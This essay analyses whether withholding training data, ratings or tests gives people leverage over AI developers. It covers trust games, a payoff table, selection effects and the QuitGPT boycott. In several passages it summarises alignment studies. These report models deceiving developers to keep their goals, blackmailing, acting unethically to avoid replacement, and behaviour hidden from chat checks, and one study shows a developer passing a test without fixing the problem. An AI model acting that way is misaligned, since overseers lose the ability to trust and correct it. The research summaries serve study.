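A data strike makes a model worse at predicting text, but it doesn't specifically penalise the developer for bad behaviour. A company whose chatbot flatters its users loses about as much as one whose chatbot is honest. Either can recover most of the loss, without conceding anything, by training more than once on the text it still has.

If the developer does agree to change, the contributors have to find out whether it has kept its word. Suppose a group of doctors is withholding case notes worth $20 million to a developer. They offer to hand them over if it trains its chatbot to admit when it is unsure of a diagnosis, which would cost $5 million. The doctors can't take the notes back afterwards, but they can refuse to supply next year's, worth $10 million. If q is the chance that they would discover a broken promise, a developer that cares only about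 money keeps the promise when:

q × $10 million > $5 million

The doctors therefore need at least an even chance of catching a breach. With only a 10% chance, they should expect the developer to break its promise, so they have no reason to hand over the notes. The deal fails even though keeping the promise would have left the developer $15 million better off. Economists call this a trust game.

Checking a promise about a model's behaviour can be very difficult. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied models that assigned ships to trading routes in an invented world. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90%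 of the time. But that figure fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter.

The two models discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate in ordinary chat. A group that had bargained for the charter and then questioned the model about it would probably not have noticed the change.

A developer can also pass a test without solving the underlying problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios much like the test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate audits. If a contract named one test as proof of good behaviour, even an honest developer could meet its terms this way.

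The doctors could improve their chances by asking for tests in which the promised behaviour conflicts with something else the model has learned to pursue. Baines and colleagues exposed the difference this way. The doctors could also demand something easier to check, such as a published audit, and supply their data in instalments. *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* suggests a "preference shift", in which contributors mark their new data as closed to AI training until a developer meets a condition on funding, governance or attribution. But this works only if developers respect the marking or the law requires them to.

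### Competitors that make no commitment

A safety commitment costs a developer more when its competitors don't make one. Suppose two developers, Larch and Maple, are each deciding whether to adopt a rule that delays new models for extra testing. The table gives their annual profits in billions of dollars, with Larch's first.

| | Maple refuses | Maple adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch refuses** | 10, 10 | 13, 6 |
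| **Larch adopts** | 6, 13 | 9, 9 |

Each developer earns $4 billion more by refusing, whatever the other does. A strike against Larch would therefore have to cost it more than $4 billion to change its choice while Maple refuses. If the strike costs Larch $2 billion and the lost business goes to Maple, Larch's profit falls to $8 billion and Maple's rises to $12 billion. Larch still refuses, and Maple gains from the strike even though it also refused.

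If both developers adopted the rule, each would lose only $1 billion compared with both refusing. An organiser might therefore do better to ask each developer to adopt the rule if the other does. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, because either developer could gain $4 billion by breaking it. Striking against both at once would also put less pressure on each, because a developer loses less when its competitor's model gets worse too.

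### Withdrawing text that expresses a value

Contributors might hope to influence a model without any agreement, by changing its training data. Suppose 10% of the 100 million contributors in the running example express concern for animals in their writing, and half of them withdraw their text because they think the developer ignores animal welfare. Then 5 million of the remaining 95 million contributors express this concern, so its share of the text falls from 10% to about 5.3%.

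In general, if a share s of the text expresses a value and a fraction w of that text disappears, then:

new share = s × (1 − w) / (1 − s × w)

This is a selection effect, because the people who leave differ systematically from those who stay. If another 10% of contributors hold the opposite view and all of them stay, their share rises to about 10.5%, and their view becomes twice as common as the strikers', though the two started out equal. Unless the strike wins a concession, it has moved the training text away from what the strikers wanted. One person who withdraws alone lowers their view's share by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

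Changing the share of training text that expresses a view does not necessarily change a model's behaviour by the same amount. A model trained on two opposing views can produce either, and post-training affects which one it produces more often. The closest experimental evidence concerns text about AI, which could teach a model how AI systems are expected to behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the text about AI in the training data. Each model answered questions that offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The second set of questions covered situations for which the team had written no training documents.

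| Text about AI in the training data | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text had an effect, but a data strike could hardly reproduce it. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and removed them regardless of who wrote them. A strike by half of the people who write about AI would leave the other half's work in place, along with quotations and copies of the strikers' own work.

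The results also suggest that a strike by people who warn about AI could make a model behave slightly better. Their articles and stories often describe systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, so withdrawing them would leave fewer examples of AI behaving badly in the training data. But the strike might instead make the model behave worse. After post-training, the model trained on extra text about bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model's earlier training data described it.

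### Adding text instead

In these experiments, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after post-training. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with extra positive text chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

In the running example, 1% of the training set is 150 billion tokens, as much as a million contributors supply. Few campaigns could write that much, but a developer can generate it with a model, as Tice and colleagues did. A developer also needs far less text if it adds it late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens inserted near the end of training. About 3,300 contributors supply that much, but they can't choose when a developer uses their text.

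These were small models that answered simple questions, and the team trained each version only once. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It inserted about 340 million tokens between pretraining and training on reasoning tasks. The documents still affected answers to the original multiple-choice questions, but less strongly.

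In more realistic conversations, the documents about good and bad behaviour had similar effects, and both often made the model behave better than one trained on neither. On tasks that required tools, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the extra documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, whichever behaviour they described. If so, a strike that removed critical writing about AI might also remove useful training data.

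Other experiments have found larger effects when developers combine documents with suitable later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical conversations about which cheeses they preferred. One had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

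Li and colleagues also used this method to stop models from acting unethically to avoid being replaced. In one model, it reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5%. Neither the documents alone nor the later training alone came close to this result. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of similar documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

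The results of Baines and colleagues limit what we can conclude from this. Even in their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, a small number of conflicting examples could reverse the effect of hundreds of millions of tokens. For rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, the documents raised that model's compliance from 19% to only 53%. Most of their tests used a single training run in one invented setting, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial models.

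Together, the experiments suggest that a developer has much more control over a model's behaviour than the people who supply its web text. A strike that halved the amount of writing about animal welfare might change how often the model raised the subject unprompted. But the developer could probably outweigh that change, in either direction, with much less text of its own.

An outside group has more control over an open model because it can do the extra training itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters anyone can download, on synthetic documents about compassion. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do this to their closed models. A group can publish similar text online, but it can't stop a developer from filtering it out. Secretly planted documents, described earlier, can be far more effective but raise ethical and legal problems.

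### Withholding ratings, demonstrations and tests

Contributors should have more leverage where developers need less data and fewer people can supply it. Preference ratings, which record the answer somebody prefers out of two, come from paid contractors and from users who rate a chatbot's replies. Contractors and specialists in subjects such as medicine write demonstrations of good answers. Academics, safety organisations and developers' own staff write tests. Users also supply material for tests, perhaps without realising it. For example, OpenAI built one test of deception from ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details.

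*Flywheels and Bargaining Power* describes a "quality freeze", in which people keep using a system but stop labelling its answers as good or bad. The effect depends on how easily the developer can get these labels elsewhere, and developers increasingly get them from models.

Kutasov and colleagues describe how little human writing one successful dataset needed. Their first attempt used about 30 million tokens of scenarios in which an AI had an opportunity to misbehave but didn't take it. This reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. Examples that included better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. The team then tried something quite different, a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. It produced these conversations in several steps:

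1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, into short sections.
2. Generate situations related to each section.
3. Have Claude write a user's question about each situation and then improve it.
4. Have Claude answer the question.
5. Have Claude rewrite the answer to fit the constitution more closely.

Only 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. In the running example, twenty contributors supply that much text. The last step was crucial, because misbehaviour was 19% without it. People still wrote the constitution and designed the process, but they worked for Anthropic. A group of outside ethicists would not have prevented any of this by refusing to write sample answers.

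AI systems are also taking over parts of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The agents measured their progress with public benchmarks, which the people who wrote them could no longer withhold.

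New and unpublished tests are a better source of leverage. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. The Data Leverage Blog predicted in March 2025 that more general models would give people great bargaining power over evaluation data.

### What preference data is worth

Shapley values can help estimate which preference data a developer would miss if it were withheld. Valuing nine sources this way would normally require training 511 models, one for every combination of sources. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires training only nine.

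Their method trains a separate model on each source and then combines the results mathematically. Suppose a model initially assigns answers A and B equal probability. Training on the first source alone makes A three times as likely as B, and training on the second alone makes A twice as likely. For one family of training methods, the team proved that ideal training on one source after the other would make A six times as likely as B. Real training only approximates this ideal. In tests on four types of model, the errors were no more than twice the normal difference between training runs.

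The team applied the method to nine parts of UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. They measured utility with three reward models, programs that score how good an answer is. Several sources had Shapley values close to zero on all three. Two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out on one reward model.

A source's value therefore depends partly on whose idea of a good answer the developer adopts. Raters who think a chatbot is too eager to please might be worth little to a developer whose reward model gives eager answers high scores. The developer would lose little if they refused to contribute, even though their judgement may be what users need. The experiment also measured the value of whole datasets, and one person's data would usually be worth less.

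### When refusing to help makes a model less safe

People who supply safety tests have a problem that novelists don't. Suppose the only pharmacologists who can check a chatbot's advice on a rare group of drugs refuse to do so until the developer makes a concession. The developer might agree, or it might release the chatbot without the check. Let r be the chance that it agrees, B the benefit of the concession, and H the harm from an unchecked release. Refusing does more good than harm on average only if:

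r × B > (1 − r) × H

The pharmacologists need more than a 50% chance of success if the benefit and the harm are equally large, and more than 75% if the harm would be three times as large as the benefit. The developer may also doubt that the pharmacologists would carry out the threat, since they care about the patients who would suffer. Refusal is more attractive if the law forbids releasing the chatbot without the check, because the developer has to wait.

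Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers could influence what companies develop, because their skills are scarce and in high demand. In 2018, for example, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military project. Employees would withhold labour rather than data, but some of them can also see whether a company keeps a promise about training, which outside contributors cannot. That makes them useful allies for an outside group, although Reis cites evidence that they have resisted military work less in recent years.

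### Moving data to another company

Giving data to a smaller competitor can have a larger effect than withholding it, as the 2021 simulations showed. However, this helps alignment only if the competitor is safer and stays safer after it grows. Helping a careful company catch up could give it more influence over industry standards, but it could also intensify the competition that made Larch and Maple reluctant to adopt a safety rule.

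Switching to another company's chatbot does not necessarily give that company any training data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* advises people to opt out of training by default and to export their conversations so they can switch companies easily. Someone who follows this advice brings the new company money and attention but no conversations to train on.

A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, a thousand times the 24 cents that one contributor's text was worth in the running example. Subscriptions have costs and the 24 cents is a rough estimate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people who subscribe have much more leverage as customers than as sources of text.

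### Proposals to slow AI by restricting data

Some campaigners want to restrict data to slow AI development as a whole. In 2023, some people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI proposed funding lawsuits by artists and writers whose work developers had copied. They argued that existing copyright and privacy laws could restrict developers sooner than new safety laws could. They compared this to an environmental group supporting residents who oppose a coal power station, even though the residents' concern is that it would spoil their view.

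Critics objected that lawsuits might be only a minor nuisance to AI companies while alienating people inside them who cared about safety. A lost case could also set a precedent that helped developers. Some critics thought the wider plan, which included environmental and employment cases, was poorly targeted, because running an AI system on nuclear power instead of coal does not make it less dangerous.

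The Anthropic case has since given both sides some support, because it made piracy expensive but not training itself. If developers lost half their text, they could make up most of the loss by training on the rest more than once, so a restriction would have to cover most useful text to slow development much.

The strongest argument for legal restrictions is that they can apply to every developer in a country at once, so a developer that complies doesn't lose ground to domestic competitors. But they don't bind developers elsewhere, and companies can still use licensed or synthetic text.

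In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a boycott of the whole technology. He argued that leading developers admit they are doing something dangerous but have no serious plan for reducing the risks. He doesn't think human extinction is a major worry, but he considers the other harms serious enough to justify a boycott. Boycotting every developer avoids rewarding a competitor, but it requires users to give up much more than switching chatbots does.

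### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, asks people to stop using ChatGPT. Its first complaints were political. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* mentions donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as well as the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applications. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in late February. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that by June the campaign's concerns included OpenAI's power, political influence and plans to sell shares to the public.

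Organisers first reported more than 17,000 pledges, then 1.5 million participants, and later over 2.5 million. Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the last figure covers people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. It therefore doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all of them had, they would have been about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

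App data gives better evidence of a short-term reaction. Live in the Future's *2.5 Million People Boycotted ChatGPT. It Didn't Save a Single Job* reports that on 28 February, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% in a day, shortly after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons. In an interview published as *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%. A percentage increase in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left, or how many of them later returned.

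We also can't attribute all of ChatGPT's losses to the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that ChatGPT was already losing ground because users were dissatisfied, competitors were stronger and alternatives were easy to try. The historian Rutger Bregman, whose appeal for the boycott appears in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting ChatGPT*, said its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year. He used this as evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable, but it also makes the boycott's effect harder to isolate.

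Some boycott participants may have saved OpenAI money by leaving. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, an online discussion of the appeal, one person who used only the free version asked whether leaving would hurt OpenAI by worrying investors or help it by reducing its computing costs. That probably depends on how much the company values a large audience. The effect of losing a paying subscriber is easier to judge.

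QuitGPT was mainly a consumer boycott. Deleting the app stops a person's future conversations from reaching OpenAI, but doesn't remove earlier ones from a trained model or affect what that person has published elsewhere. Most of QuitGPT's demands also concerned the company's politics and customers, not how ChatGPT behaves. The uninstall and download figures therefore provide no evidence on whether withholding data can change a model's alignment. They do show that many people will react within days to an AI company's decision when a competitor offers a similar product.

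### Where withholding is most promising

The best argument for such campaigns is that people can take part with very little effort or loss. Switching off training on chatbot conversations takes a moment and leaves the chatbot just as useful. In the most favourable version of the threshold game, even a selfish person would gain by taking part if it cost them one cent instead of $1, though still not when turnout was very uncertain.

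Scarce experts may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. A public campaign can also work even if the missing conversations make no measurable difference to the model, because investors, employees and politicians may respond to a million people opting out.

One objection is that the people most likely to withhold data for the sake of better alignment are often those whose influence on the model we would most want to keep. When they leave, a larger share of the text and ratings comes from people who care less. The developer can also replace much of what they supplied and write its own alignment data. If it makes them a promise, they may be unable to tell whether it has kept it. These objections are strongest against a mass withdrawal of public writing, which gives up whatever influence the writing had and puts very little pressure on the developer.

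The arguments against withholding are weaker for a small group with unpublished tests that a developer needs repeatedly. Such a group could offer to run its tests on each new model if the developer agrees to publish the results. The group would keep the tests private, and everyone could see whether the developer had published the results. Publishing the tests would let other researchers use them and might improve more models, but the group would then have nothing left to withhold.
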